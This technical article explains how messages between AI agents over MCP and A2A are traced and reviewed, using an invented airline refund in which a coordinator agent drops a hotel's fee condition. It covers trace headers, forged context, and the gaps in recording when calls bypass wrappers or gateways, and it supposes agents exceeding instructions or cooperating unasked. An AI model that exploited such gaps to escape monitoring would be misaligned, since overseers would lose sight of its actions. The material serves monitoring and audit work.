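# Tracing and Reviewing the Messages Between AI Agents

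## What is recorded when AI agents send each other messages

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools over several steps, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent refunding a trip may look up the booking, search the fare rules, write to another program and issue the payment, and the model decides as it goes which steps to take and in what order. In a multi-agent system, several agents share the work and send one another requests, answers and instructions. An inter-agent message is anything one agent sends that another reads, whether it travels over a standard protocol or another route, such as a shared file.

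Companies want a record of the messages their agents exchange, but many do not yet have a good way to use one. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of surveyed companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% had a mature system for governing them. It is not yet clear whether anyone can review the complete record once many agents are at work, or how much is lost when software samples, classifies or summarises it instead. The answers depend largely on what the record contains.

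### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for how an agent calls tools and data sources on a server. It first shipped in November 2024, according to PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026). The MCP specification names three parties: the host, which is the application built around the language model; the client, a connector inside that application; and the server, which can offer tools (functions the model can execute), resources (data it can read) or prompts (ready-made templates). When the fifth version came out in July 2026, the protocol's software kits were being downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

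The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard that lets one agent give tasks to another and receive results. Google announced it on April 9, 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). The first stable version followed in March 2026. More than 150 organizations now back the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant with agents inside apps.

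*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) uses a restaurant to explain the different roles of MCP and A2A. The manager's agent reads the restaurant's own inventory through MCP, then asks a supplier's agent for an ingredient through A2A. The supplier has already published an "agent card" describing what its agent can do and how to reach it. The supplier's agent may reply at once, or it may open a task with its own identifier, report progress, pause to ask for more information and then deliver a result. While working, it may consult private data and call its own tools, none of which the restaurant needs access to. The restaurant's record of the exchange can therefore contain the request, the updates and the result, but not how the supplier's agent produced the result.

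### An invented refund

In this invented example, an airline sells trips that include hotel nights. A customer cancels a trip at 8:15 pm and asks for a refund, and the airline's coordinator agent takes the request. The coordinator uses A2A to ask an agent at the hotel partner, a separate company, about the cancellation fee. The hotel partner's agent replies, "waived if cancelled before 6 pm". The airline also has a policy agent that checks refunds against its rules, and the coordinator tells it only "fee waived". The policy agent approves a full refund. The coordinator then calls a payments server over MCP, and the server issues the refund without deducting the $400 fee that the customer owed.

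The hotel's answer was correct, and the policy agent's decision was reasonable given what it had read. The payments server carried out the coordinator's request, and every call returned success.

Suppose the airline handles 10,000 such requests a day. Each request involves 12 messages between agents, of about 500 tokens each (a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word), and its transcripts total 60,000 tokens. In a day, the agents send 120,000 messages containing 60 million tokens, and the transcripts total 600 million tokens. The messages are only a tenth of that text, and the rest is the agents' instructions, the documents and tool results they read, and their reasoning where the system records it.

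### One event, four records

Take the moment at which the hotel's answer reaches the coordinator. Four kinds of record can preserve it, and they preserve very different things.

A log is a timestamped text record of an event, in the definition of OpenTelemetry's *Logs* (OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does). The airline's log might contain this line:

```
20:31:07 INFO service=coordinator event=reply_received from=hotel-agent task_state=completed
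```

A span is the record of one timed operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a request to another agent. It has a start, an end and a place in something larger. With the identifiers cut down to two characters, the span for the coordinator's question to the hotel could look like this:

```
{
  "name": "send message to hotel agent",
  "trace_id": "T1",  "span_id": "S2",  "parent_id": "S1",
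  "start_time": "20:31:05.0",  "end_time": "20:31:07.1",
  "status": "Unset"
}
```

A trace consists of all the spans that share one identifier because they belong to the same request. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes how the parent identifiers arrange them in a hierarchy, with a root span at the top that has no parent. Here is the refund, leaving out the calls to the language model:

```
T1
  S1  handle refund request             11.4 s   Unset
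      S2  send message to hotel agent    2.1 s   Unset   A2A
      S3  send message to policy agent   3.6 s   Unset
      S4  call payments server           0.7 s   Unset   MCP
```

The transcript is the full text of what one agent read, wrote and did during a run, including its reasoning where that is recorded. The coordinator's transcript contains, in order, its instructions, the customer's request, its question to the hotel, the reply "waived if cancelled before 6 pm", any reasoning the model wrote about that reply, and the message "fee waived". A reader who compares the reply with the later message can see the mistake in a few seconds. Nobody could find it in the log line, span or trace shown above, because they don't include the message text. Developers can choose to copy that text into a span or log line.

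Writers use these words differently. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent trace" for everything a run generates or consumes, including retrieved documents and messages between agents. This meaning is closer to a transcript than to the tree of spans above.

### Tracing before agents

Engineers invented spans and traces to diagnose problems in distributed systems, not to record messages between AI agents. A single Google search could involve thousands of machines and many services built by different teams, and an engineer who noticed that searches were slow often could not tell which service was causing the delay. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's solution, which the company had by then used for more than two years.

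To show which of millions of messages belonged to the same search, Dapper gave every record a tag that pointed back to the original request. The alternative was to infer this statistically from the times at which messages left and arrived, which takes a lot of data. Nearly all of Google's programs communicated through the same few libraries, so the team put the tagging code there. The C++ part was fewer than 1,000 lines, and most developers never had to think about tagging.

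Dapper also limited what it recorded, in ways that matter for agents. It stored the name of each call but not the contents, which might include data that the engineers had no right to see, though developers could add their own notes to a span. The average span took up 426 bytes. Dapper also kept traces for only a small share of requests. When the team traced every request in a web search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3%; when it traced one request in 1,024, any effect was too small to measure. Sigelman and colleagues thought a busy service lost little by this, since a notable pattern that shows up once "will surface thousands of times". They seem to have been right about finding delays, as the team behind Google's advertisement review service estimated that Dapper's data had helped it improve latency by two orders of magnitude.

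Elsewhere, each seller of monitoring tools had its own format, and customers who changed sellers had to remove the old seller's code from their programs. Two attempts at a common format, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, merged in May 2019 to form OpenTelemetry, according to the project's history. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports that the project's JavaScript package alone had more than 1.36 billion downloads in the twelve months before May 2026. In that announcement, the foundation, which hosts the project, declared it ready for widespread production use. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and directs developers to OpenTelemetry for structured records, as the AI Alliance, an industry group, explained when the draft was under review.

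The part of OpenTelemetry that covers agents is much newer. OpenTelemetry still calls its naming rules for generative AI "emerging", and AGNTCY's *Observability SDK*, the documentation for an open-source toolkit, notes that multi-agent systems have no universal schema yet.

### What agents change

Dapper's users could do much of their work without seeing the contents of a call, because the method's name usually indicated its purpose.

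The name of an A2A call reveals almost nothing about what the agents said, whereas an engineer who saw a call to a spell-checking service knew roughly what the two programs had exchanged. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the operation as SendMessage, or SendStreamingMessage for the version with live updates. An agent uses the same operation to ask about a fee as to tell another agent to cancel a thousand bookings, and the meaning is in free text. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues also find that the hierarchy of spans and the labels on them have a fixed structure, while user questions, retrieved documents and model messages are largely unstructured. Software can easily count and filter the labels, but a person or a model has to read the messages to sort them by meaning.

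The path through the system also varies from one request to the next. Sigelman and colleagues report that the dependencies among Google's services changed too often for anyone to work them out from configuration files alone, but programmers had still written the steps in advance. The coordinator agent picks its steps while it runs. For one refund it asks the hotel, and for the next it may find a fee in the booking record and ask nobody. This makes gaps in a trace hard to interpret. If there is no span for a question to the hotel, perhaps the agent never asked, or perhaps it asked by a route that nobody had set up to record.

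Success codes are the third difference. The codes recorded for the refund are accurate, but they show only whether an operation ran, not whether $400 should have left the airline's account. An A2A task can end as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and the hotel's task ended as completed. The changelog for the current version of MCP, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires every result to carry a type, which is "complete" for an ordinary result, and the payments server's result had that type. A tool's response also has a separate error flag, which stays at "false" when the tool has worked, as shown in hed0rah's developer cheat sheet, *Model Context Protocol*. The spans all have the status "Unset", which in OpenTelemetry means that the operation finished without an error.

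Ordinary software also returns wrong answers with success codes, but the fault is usually in a particular line of code, and the same input will often reproduce it. A language model may word its message differently on a second run and keep the hotel's condition, so the text from the first run can be the only evidence that anything went wrong.

### Debugging, audit and oversight

How much of this text someone needs depends on their purpose. An engineer who is debugging starts from a known failure, such as the $400 that someone in accounts noticed. The engineer wants the trace of that one request, to see which agents took part and in what order, and then the exact inputs and outputs of the few steps that look suspicious. Timings and model versions also help. The day's other 9,999 requests are useful mainly for comparison.

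An auditor asks who was allowed to do what, and on what grounds. If the airline and the hotel dispute who should bear the loss, the auditor needs the exact wording of the messages between the companies, the identity of the agent that approved the refund, and evidence that it had the authority to do so. The survey of agent logs treats permissions as a separate category because an agent's identity alone does not establish that it was entitled to act. The auditor also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record since. Even a full sequence of events may not settle the matter. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent traces, point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it. The hotel's answer, for example, led to the full refund even though, for a cancellation at 8.15 pm, it was a reason to refuse one.

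Oversight of behaviour is the most demanding of the three because it begins without a complaint. The customer who received $400 too much is unlikely to report it, and if the accounts department also misses the error, nobody starts debugging. A reviewer would have to search for problems without knowing which request to open or what kind of fault to expect. Agents might habitually drop conditions, exceed their instructions, or cooperate in ways nobody asked for. Finding such faults requires the text of many runs, including the reasoning where it exists. The reviewer also needs to see different agents' messages together, because "fee waived" looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the hotel's answer.

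The airline's messages are easy to store, but there are far too many for any staff to read. At roughly four bytes a token, its 600 million tokens take up about 2.4 gigabytes a day, while Google's clusters were already producing more than a terabyte of sampled trace data a day in 2010. But Google's engineers could use Dapper to search their traces by service, machine and time, and open only a handful. The airline's reviewers would have to read the equivalent of several thousand novels every day.

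## How a trace follows a message across MCP and A2A

A reviewer can compare the hotel's answer with the coordinator's "fee waived" only after finding both messages among the day's 120,000. Tracing software makes this possible by sending a few identifiers, called the trace context, with each message so that the receiver's spans join the sender's trace. The identifiers work well when one program calls another directly and both support them. Agents often communicate less directly, and the identifiers can then go missing or mislead the reader.

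### The three headers

Dapper could use a private format because Google owned both ends of every call. The airline and the hotel need a common one, and W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) provides it. W3C is the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body for the web, and the document is a finished standard. It defines a header named traceparent, a header being a labelled line that comes before the body of an HTTP request. The coordinator's question to the hotel could carry this one:

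```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c7e02d9f4b6835-2b7e41d09c5f8a36-01
```

Hyphens separate the four fields, and each field consists of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f).

| Field | Value here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | Version of the format |
| Trace identifier | 7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c7e02d9f4b6835 | The same for every span in this refund; the full form of the earlier "T1" |
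| Parent identifier | 2b7e41d09c5f8a36 | The caller's current span, the earlier "S2", which becomes the parent of the receiver's span |
| Flags | 01 | Eight on/off switches; 01 means that the caller may have recorded its side |

Version 00 uses only one of the eight switches, called "sampled". It is only a recommendation to the receiver, because the caller may be malicious or faulty, or the receiver may be too busy to record everything. A second edition of the standard adds a switch that, when on, indicates that at least the last seven bytes of the trace identifier are random. J. Kalyana Sundaram, who submitted the draft for review, explains that other systems can then use the identifier to decide which traces to keep.

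The tracestate header gives each monitoring product room for data of its own, in a list of up to 32 entries with the newest on the left. Suppose the airline uses a product called AirMon and the hotel uses one called InnTrace. The coordinator sends the first line below, and when the hotel's agent calls a third company, it sends the second:

```
tracestate: airmon=2b7e41d09c5f8a36
tracestate: inntrace=5ea4b8c36f2d719a,airmon=2b7e41d09c5f8a36
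```

If the third company also uses AirMon, its copy can find the last span that AirMon recorded, even though InnTrace came in between.

The baggage header carries the application's own labels, such as "channel=web" or a case number. Every later service can copy them into its logs, so an engineer could find the records of one case even if the trace identifier had changed. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* (2024), a late draft of the standard, requires software to pass on all the labels if there are at most 64 and they total at most 8,192 bytes. Above either limit, software may drop labels in any order.

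None of these headers contains the agents' messages. They only help someone find the records that might.

### One identifier through the refund

The customer's request reaches the airline without a traceparent, so the coordinator's instrumentation generates a trace identifier and opens the first span. For every call after that, it keeps the trace identifier and puts the span for that particular call in the parent field. Here is the question to the hotel over A2A, where "ROLE_USER" is the protocol's label for the side that hands out the task:

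```
POST /a2a HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c7e02d9f4b6835-2b7e41d09c5f8a36-01
tracestate: airmon=2b7e41d09c5f8a36
baggage: channel=web

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "req-1",
  "method": "SendMessage",
  "params": {
    "message": {
      "role": "ROLE_USER",
      "messageId": "msg-1",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "What is the cancellation fee for booking 8841?" }
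      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The hotel's software reads the traceparent and opens its own span, 5ea4b8c36f2d719a, with 2b7e41d09c5f8a36 as the parent. If the hotel's agent then queries a booking system, it sends the same trace identifier with its own span identifier in the parent field.

The coordinator next writes to the policy agent, with 3c85f2a16d0e7b49 in the parent field. Finally it calls the payments server over MCP, where the identifiers move from the headers into the message:

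```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "booking": "8841", "refund": "full" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c7e02d9f4b6835-4d93a7b25e1c608f-01",
      "tracestate": "airmon=4d93a7b25e1c608f",
      "baggage": "channel=web"
    }
  }
}
```

If every program has done its part, the spans form this tree (leaving out the policy agent's own spans and the calls to the language model):

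```
trace 7c1e...
  1a6f...  handle refund request             airline
      2b7e...  send message to hotel agent       airline
          5ea4...  answer fee question               hotel
      3c85...  send message to policy agent      airline
      4d93...  call payments server              airline
          6fb5...  issue refund                      payments server
```

However, the airline's engineers may never see the hotel's line. The headers carry identifiers and not records, so the hotel's span stays in the hotel's monitoring system unless the hotel sends it elsewhere. If it doesn't, an airline engineer has to give someone at the hotel the trace identifier and ask them to look it up.

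### Why MCP puts the context inside the message

Trace identifiers placed inside each MCP message work over both of MCP's standard transports, as the monitoring company OpenObserve points out. A host often starts a server as a program on the same computer and exchanges JSON messages with it through a pipe, a channel from one program's output to another's input. A pipe has no headers that could hold the identifiers. The other transport, Streamable HTTP, has headers, but a server can send several messages over one open response, and the headers are sent only once, before the first message. MCP messages already had a field for extra data, `_meta`, inside `params`.

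Developers were already using the `_meta` field to carry trace context before the Model Context Protocol's documents mentioned it. SEP-414, a proposal that now has Final status, documents the practice. It reserves three keys in `_meta` (`traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`), with values in W3C's formats. Keys that developers add normally need a prefix based on a domain name, so that two companies don't use the same key for different things. SEP-414 exempts these three because existing software already sent them without a prefix.

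The exact key name matters because the receiver looks for a particular one. In a TypeScript demonstration at AI Engineer's 2025 conference, the client put fields named `traceId`, `spanId`, `traceFlags` and `isRemote` into `_meta`. A server that looked only for `traceparent` would have found nothing and started a new trace. In a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a related standard for communication between client applications and agents, Adrian Cole similarly warns that one side might write `_meta.traceparent` and the other `_meta.otel.traceparent`.

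Support among the software kits is uneven. According to SEP-414, the C# kit already follows the convention, and so does a Go package documented in pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026). According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, the official Python package passes on trace context automatically from version 2, but version 1 needs patches to its internals. If the airline's payments server ran on an unpatched version 1, it would ignore the valid identifiers that the coordinator sent with every refund.

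### How A2A carries it

A2A usually runs over HTTP, so the ordinary traceparent header is enough. Openlayer's *A2A Protocol*, the documentation of another monitoring company, explains that the caller's instrumentation adds the header, the receiver's reads it, and the spans from both processes share one trace identifier. The Python kit includes OpenTelemetry support, and the JavaScript kit relies on OpenTelemetry's general instrumentation for HTTP. The tracing works only if both the calling and receiving companies have installed and switched on the instrumentation, although Openlayer calls it automatic.

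A2A can also run over gRPC, another way for programs to call each other, where the field's name may differ. Aion, which publishes its own extensions to A2A, uses traceparent for gRPC as well, but the *W3C trace context overview* for Dapr, a runtime for distributed applications, gives the name as grpc-trace-bin. Programs that use different names will fail to connect their spans over gRPC, even if each handles HTTP correctly.

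The protocol also has identifiers that are not part of tracing, including the task identifier and a context identifier, which groups the tasks and messages of one conversation. Both agents need these to continue the work, so they appear in the airline's requests and the hotel's replies. If the traces fail to join, the airline and the hotel can still match their records by task identifier, provided each has written it into its spans or logs. But the task identifier covers only the exchange with the hotel, so the payments server never receives it unless the coordinator's developers pass it on.

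### Should the answer carry a trace back?

tRPC, whose toolkit connects agents written in Go, explains that A2A deliberately does not cover the steps behind the hotel's answer. Developers can add them through extensions, which an agent declares on its agent card and a caller switches on with a header. Several developers have written tracing extensions, but they disagree about whether trace data should come back with the answer.

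Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one that returns it. The answering agent attaches a ResponseTrace, a log of the requests it made, in which each step is a call either to a tool or to another agent. If the second agent supports the extension too, its log can go inside the first. In simplified form, the airline might receive this from the hotel:

```
ResponseTrace
  ToolInvocation     look up booking 8841
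  AgentInvocation    ask rates agent
      ToolInvocation     read cancellation terms
```

tRPC's toolkit also sends back execution data, because some of its users wanted to see a remote agent's path for debugging or audit. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation describes a variant that returns evidence for the answer. The team behind it found that a reply such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" gave readers no means of checking it. Their extension adds the query that produced the number, the age of each source and any caveats.

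Aion's extension works in the opposite direction. It sends traceparent, tracestate and baggage with the request, and its documentation advises that servers "should not return trace state" in their responses. The two sides are supposed to match their records in a shared monitoring system.

Aion's approach reveals less, which matters because the hotel's steps could expose its suppliers, its internal tools or how it sets prices. The approach also fits existing tracing products, which expect spans to arrive separately from answers. W3C warns that trace headers in responses can accidentally reach outsiders, and recommends sending them only to systems that took part in the trace.

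But a shared monitoring system is a lot to ask of two companies. Without one, the airline learns nothing about the hotel's side unless the hotel cooperates afterward, perhaps during a dispute over $400. A returned log reaches the airline immediately, but the airline has to trust the log, because the hotel's software writes it and can leave things out. For agents within one company, Aion's approach seems clearly better. Between companies, a short returned log is probably worth the exposure when money is at stake. W3C may eventually offer something in between. Its *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) plans a way to carry context in responses, which would show the caller where to look without listing the steps.

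Neither kind of extension would have caught the mistake in the refund, which the airline's own coordinator made.

### Common names for spans

Once the spans are in one trace, software still has to recognise them. One developer might label a model call "llm_request" and another "ask_model", so a search for either name would miss calls labelled with the other. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are lists of agreed names that avoid this problem.

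| Operation | Span name under the conventions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Call to an agent | invoke_agent and the agent's name | invoke_agent hotel-agent |
| Call to a model | the operation and the model's name | chat model-x |
| Use of a tool | execute_tool and the tool's name | execute_tool issue_refund |
| MCP request | the MCP method and its target | tools/call issue_refund |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also distinguishes calls to remote agents, usually labelled CLIENT, from calls within the same process, usually labelled INTERNAL. The coordinator's message to the hotel would therefore be a CLIENT span. Other fields hold the agent's identifier and version, the model, the number of tokens and a conversation identifier. The conversation identifier field seems a natural place for A2A's context identifier. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* describes fields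 for the MCP method and protocol version.

The conventions make the text that the model read an "Opt-In" field. Instrumentation can follow them in full and still leave out of the trace the text in which the hotel's condition was lost.

These names are also provisional. The agent page has the status Development, and so does OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which covers model calls. Under both, developers of older instrumentation should keep emitting the old version by default and offer the newest as an option. Two agents in one trace may therefore use different names for the same thing. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, and the old page is no longer maintained, according to the notice on it, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. The new repository still had the status Development and no official release on August 21, 2026, according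 to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), an article for the gateway company TrueFoundry. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timetable for a stable version but judged that the main concepts had settled.

A change of span names won't disconnect the hotel's span from the airline's, because traceparent belongs to a finished standard. But it may well break a saved search or an automatic alert that relies on the old names.

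### Where the chain breaks

The tree above assumes that the hotel's software accepts the airline's identifiers. Often a receiver starts a new trace instead, and W3C's rules require this if the traceparent is missing or invalid. Even one capital letter in the parent field makes it invalid. A receiver may also start a new trace on purpose, for privacy, although W3C asks the makers of tracing tools to keep this rare. The airline's trace then ends at its question to the hotel, and the hotel has a separate trace with its own identifier. protoLabs' *A2A Langfuse Trace Propagation* describes a partial fix. The receiving agent keeps its own trace but stores the caller's trace and span identifiers as extra fields, so an operator can search for every trace that came from one request. When protoLabs wrote the document, the receiving half worked but the sending half was still planned, so nothing yet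 supplied the identifiers.

#### Long tasks and queues

Suppose the hotel's agent needs a staff member to confirm the fee, and the answer arrives the next morning. The airline's original request ended within seconds, when the hotel acknowledged the task. The airline gets the answer either by asking again later or through a notification from the hotel. Both involve a new HTTP request, which may start a new trace. Aion's extension does not require the hotel to repeat the original identifiers in its task updates or notifications, so the airline has to match the answer to the refund by task identifier.

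With a queue, the coordinator leaves a message with an intermediary and the hotel's agent collects it later, so there may be no HTTP request between the two to carry a header. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*, which documents A2A over such a system, instead puts a trace identifier in the data that accompanies each message. The program where a task enters the system creates the identifier, and every agent that sends the message on has to include it unchanged. An engineer can then use the identifier to collect all the messages of a task, but each message also needs an equivalent of the parent field to show which message led to it.

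A shared file has neither headers nor a metadata field. If one agent writes a note and another reads it an hour later, the tracing system records the write and the read as unrelated operations, unless a developer has added code to store the identifiers with the note.

#### Several messages behind one answer

A span has only one parent. That suits a chain of calls, but agents often combine what they have read. For example, the payments server might collect 200 approved refunds and send them to the bank in one transfer at midnight. If the transfer's span had the mistaken $400 refund as its parent, the trace would not link the other 199 refunds to the transfer that paid them.

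OpenTelemetry's solution is the span link, a reference from one span to another that need not be its parent and may belong to a different trace. The transfer's span can have 200 links, one for each refund:

```
{
  "name": "send transfer to bank",
  "trace_id": "d20b6e7f41c85a93be07f1462c9d3a58",
  "span_id": "70c6dae5814f93bc",
  "links": [
    { "trace_id": "7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c7e02d9f4b6835",
      "span_id": "6fb5c9d4703e82ab" },
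    ...
  ]
}
```

Links would help within the refund too. In the tree, the question to the hotel and the message to the policy agent are both children of the coordinator's first span, but nothing connects them directly. A link from the message to the question would record that the coordinator had the hotel's answer when it wrote "fee waived". Developers usually have to add such links themselves, because general HTTP instrumentation records two separate calls. The link would show only that the answer was available, not that it influenced the message, which is much harder to establish.

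Links also help with restarts and long tasks. The hotel can start its own trace and link it to the airline's question, and the airline can link the next morning's answer to the previous evening's refund. Openlayer offers a similar choice between one merged trace and separate, linked traces.

#### Retries

Suppose the payments server issues a refund but its reply never arrives, and the coordinator's software sends the call again. Careful instrumentation opens a new span for the second attempt, so the trace shows two calls, each with the server's span beneath it. If the software simply resends the old message with the old `_meta`, both of the server's spans have the same parent, and an engineer can tell them apart only by their times. Either way, the engineer can see that the customer may have received the money twice. The trace can't prevent a second refund; to do that, the payments server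 needs an identifier for the refund itself, so that it can recognise the repeat.

Agents add another kind of retry. The model may generate a new request after a timeout message, perhaps with a different amount. The trace shows this as an ordinary new call, so a reader has to compare the arguments to discover that it was a second attempt.

#### Forged and leaked context

A traceparent carries no signature, so anyone who has seen the refund's trace identifier can put it on another message, and a receiver that accepts every identifier will record that message as part of the refund. An auditor therefore can't treat a message's presence in a trace as proof of who sent it. W3C also warns that an attacker can abuse a public service by reusing identifiers until the monitoring data is useless, or by setting the sampled flag in every request to increase the victim's tracing bill. It suggests treating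 authenticated and unauthenticated callers differently, and limiting how much the service records.

Context can also reveal information to a partner. If the airline asks the same hotel company about two bookings under one trace identifier, the company can infer that both belong to one transaction. W3C considers the privacy risk of traceparent theoretical rather than practical. Tracestate can reveal which monitoring software the airline uses. Baggage is the most dangerous of the three because a developer can put anything in it, and later services may pass it on to companies the airline has never dealt with. Under Aion, receivers should also treat baggage as untrusted input, log only the labels on an approved list, and remove control characters that an attacker could use to forge log lines.

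A cautious airline would remove the `baggage` and `tracestate` fields from messages leaving the company and keep only `traceparent`. A cautious hotel would start its own trace, link it to the airline's span and mark the airline's identifiers as unverified. The two companies could still match their records if they agreed to, and neither could insert spans into the other's traces.

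## Where the recording is done and what each place can see

A trace identifier helps an engineer find the records of a refund, but a program has to make those records. That program can run inside the agent, on a server that the agent's traffic passes through, or in the operating system the agent runs on. Depending on where the program runs, the airline may have a record of the hotel's exact words, a record only that a reply arrived, or no record at all.

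### Inside the agent's code

Most recording tools are part of the agent's own program. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that puts a wrapper around each of the agent's public functions. Suppose the coordinator has a function called `ask_hotel`. Each time the coordinator calls it, the wrapper does the following:

1. It writes a "start" event with the function's name, the time and a summary of the arguments.
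2. It runs the original function.
3. If the result contains a marked-off passage of the model's reasoning, it stores that passage as a separate event and passes on the rest.
4. It writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an "error" event if the function failed.

AgentTrace also patches common Python libraries for web requests, databases and caches, so each use produces a span. The events go to a local file, OpenTelemetry, or both.

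The word "summary" matters here. AlSayyad and colleagues mention the number of arguments and the type of the result as typical details, so the record of the hotel's answer could be as thin as this:

```
start      ask_hotel   arguments: 1
complete   ask_hotel   result type: text   duration: 2.1 s
```

Their design also calls for recording the language model's raw prompts and replies, where the hotel's condition would appear in full. But the record format they specify lists only excerpts of the model's thoughts, plans and reflections.

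Other tools treat a message between agents as an event of its own. The AGNTCY toolkit has ready-made instrumentation for A2A and MCP, and developers mark any other functions they want to record. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates one span when an agent sends a message and another when the recipient gets it. Both spans name the two agents and hold a short preview of the text and a hash computed from the whole message. An engineer can use the hash to check whether a stored copy matches what the agent sent, but nobody can recover the text from it. If the hotel's condition came at the end of a 500-token reply, the preview might well leave it out.

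All these tools miss whatever bypasses the functions they wrap. If the coordinator writes a short script and runs it, the wrapper records one call to "run script", however many messages the script sends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does not pass its telemetry settings to the programs it starts, including MCP servers, according to its documentation. AgentTrace is also built so that a logging failure never stops the agent. This is sensible for a refund system, but a gap in the record may go unnoticed.

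AlSayyad and colleagues describe AgentTrace's overhead as minimal but report no measurement.

### At a gateway

A gateway is a server placed between agents, or between agents and the models and tools they use. To add one, developers only have to change the address to which the agents' code sends its requests.

#### Between the agent and its model

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a gateway of this kind, a model proxy, to collect 380 runs from three agent systems. The proxy stores the messages and settings in each agent's request, forwards them to the model, then stores the response and returns it to the agent. Where the proxy can observe tool calls, it also stores their names, inputs and results.

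A language model can only act on text that a program has put in its prompt. A model proxy therefore records everything the agent's model receives, however it got there. In the refund case, the proxy would record "waived if cancelled before 6 pm" in a prompt to the coordinator's model and "fee waived" in the response, so a reviewer could find the mistake in a single record.

The proxy is less good at identifying who said what. Chen and colleagues extract agents' names by pattern matching, such as finding a line that begins with "Planner:". This works as long as systems label their messages consistently. The proxy also records decisions better than their effects. A model's response that asks for a refund doesn't prove that the payments server issued one, and the server's answer appears in the proxy's record only if the agent gives it to the model.

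#### Between the agent and its tools

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, put their gateway on the other side of the agent and record no message text at all. They want to know under whose authority an agent acted. When a person or service authorises an agent to do something, the gateway creates an identifier for that authorisation and attaches it to every tool call that follows, including calls by any further agents that take over part of the work. It also translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs, such as read, write, share and invoke. If the identifier is missing, the gateway marks the event as "unknown" instead of leaving the field blank. The refund might produce this event:

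```
authorisation: refund-8841     agent:  coordinator
action:        invoke          target: payments/issue_refund
trace:         7c1e...         outcome: success
```

A trace identifier alone can't reliably group the actions taken under an authorisation, because one authorisation may lead to several unconnected traces, and one trace may contain actions under several authorisations. Mishra and Sharad tested this on simulated workflows in which 60–80% of events had trace identifiers. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of the actions under an authorisation when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when they retried often. In a third workflow, where each authorisation happened to produce one connected trace, the median was 100%. The gateway's score is perfect by design for every event that passes through it, so the experiment measures how badly grouping by trace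 can fail.

The gateway added 247 bytes to each event, for a total of 588. It delayed a typical call by 0.01 milliseconds, and 95% of calls by no more than 0.29 milliseconds. These figures come from a small test with about 70,000 events, and Mishra and Sharad expect higher ones in production. At 588 bytes each, records of the airline's 120,000 daily messages would take up about 71 megabytes, compared with 2.4 gigabytes for the transcripts. The records are smaller because they leave out the text, so they would not show that the condition was dropped.

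Commercial gateways often cover both models and tools. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes one that logs every model or MCP call passing through it, including calls from uninstrumented scripts. Agents that already produce their own spans keep them, and the gateway adds its spans underneath. No gateway records a call that goes straight to the model or tool. Mishra and Sharad can detect such a bypass only indirectly, by noticing that an agent has no recorded calls to a tool it should have used.

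#### What a delay can do

A third of a millisecond is negligible compared with a model call that takes seconds. But delays can add up in systems that exchange many messages, and Seyedghorban and colleagues tested this by delaying a single message between two agents by one second. They ran 30 programming tasks five times under each condition. In a simple two-agent demonstration, the delay lengthened the run by 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents play roles in a software company, the mean increase was 59 seconds and the median was 6.6 seconds.

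The gap between those two numbers suggests that a few very slow runs account for most of the mean, and agents' running times vary anyway. A one-second delay is also more than 3,000 times as long as the one Mishra and Sharad measured. The result is still a good reason to test a gateway on complete tasks, not just single calls.

### From the operating system

Wrappers and gateways record only what the agent sends through them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead records from the operating system, which every program must use to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It uses eBPF, which lets small, safety-checked programs run inside the operating system's core.

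AgentSight collects two streams of events. Agents encrypt their traffic to the model, so one eBPF program attaches to the encryption library's read and write functions and copies the unencrypted text. Another records which programs the agent starts, which files it opens and which network connections it makes. A filter keeps only events from the agent and the programs it starts.

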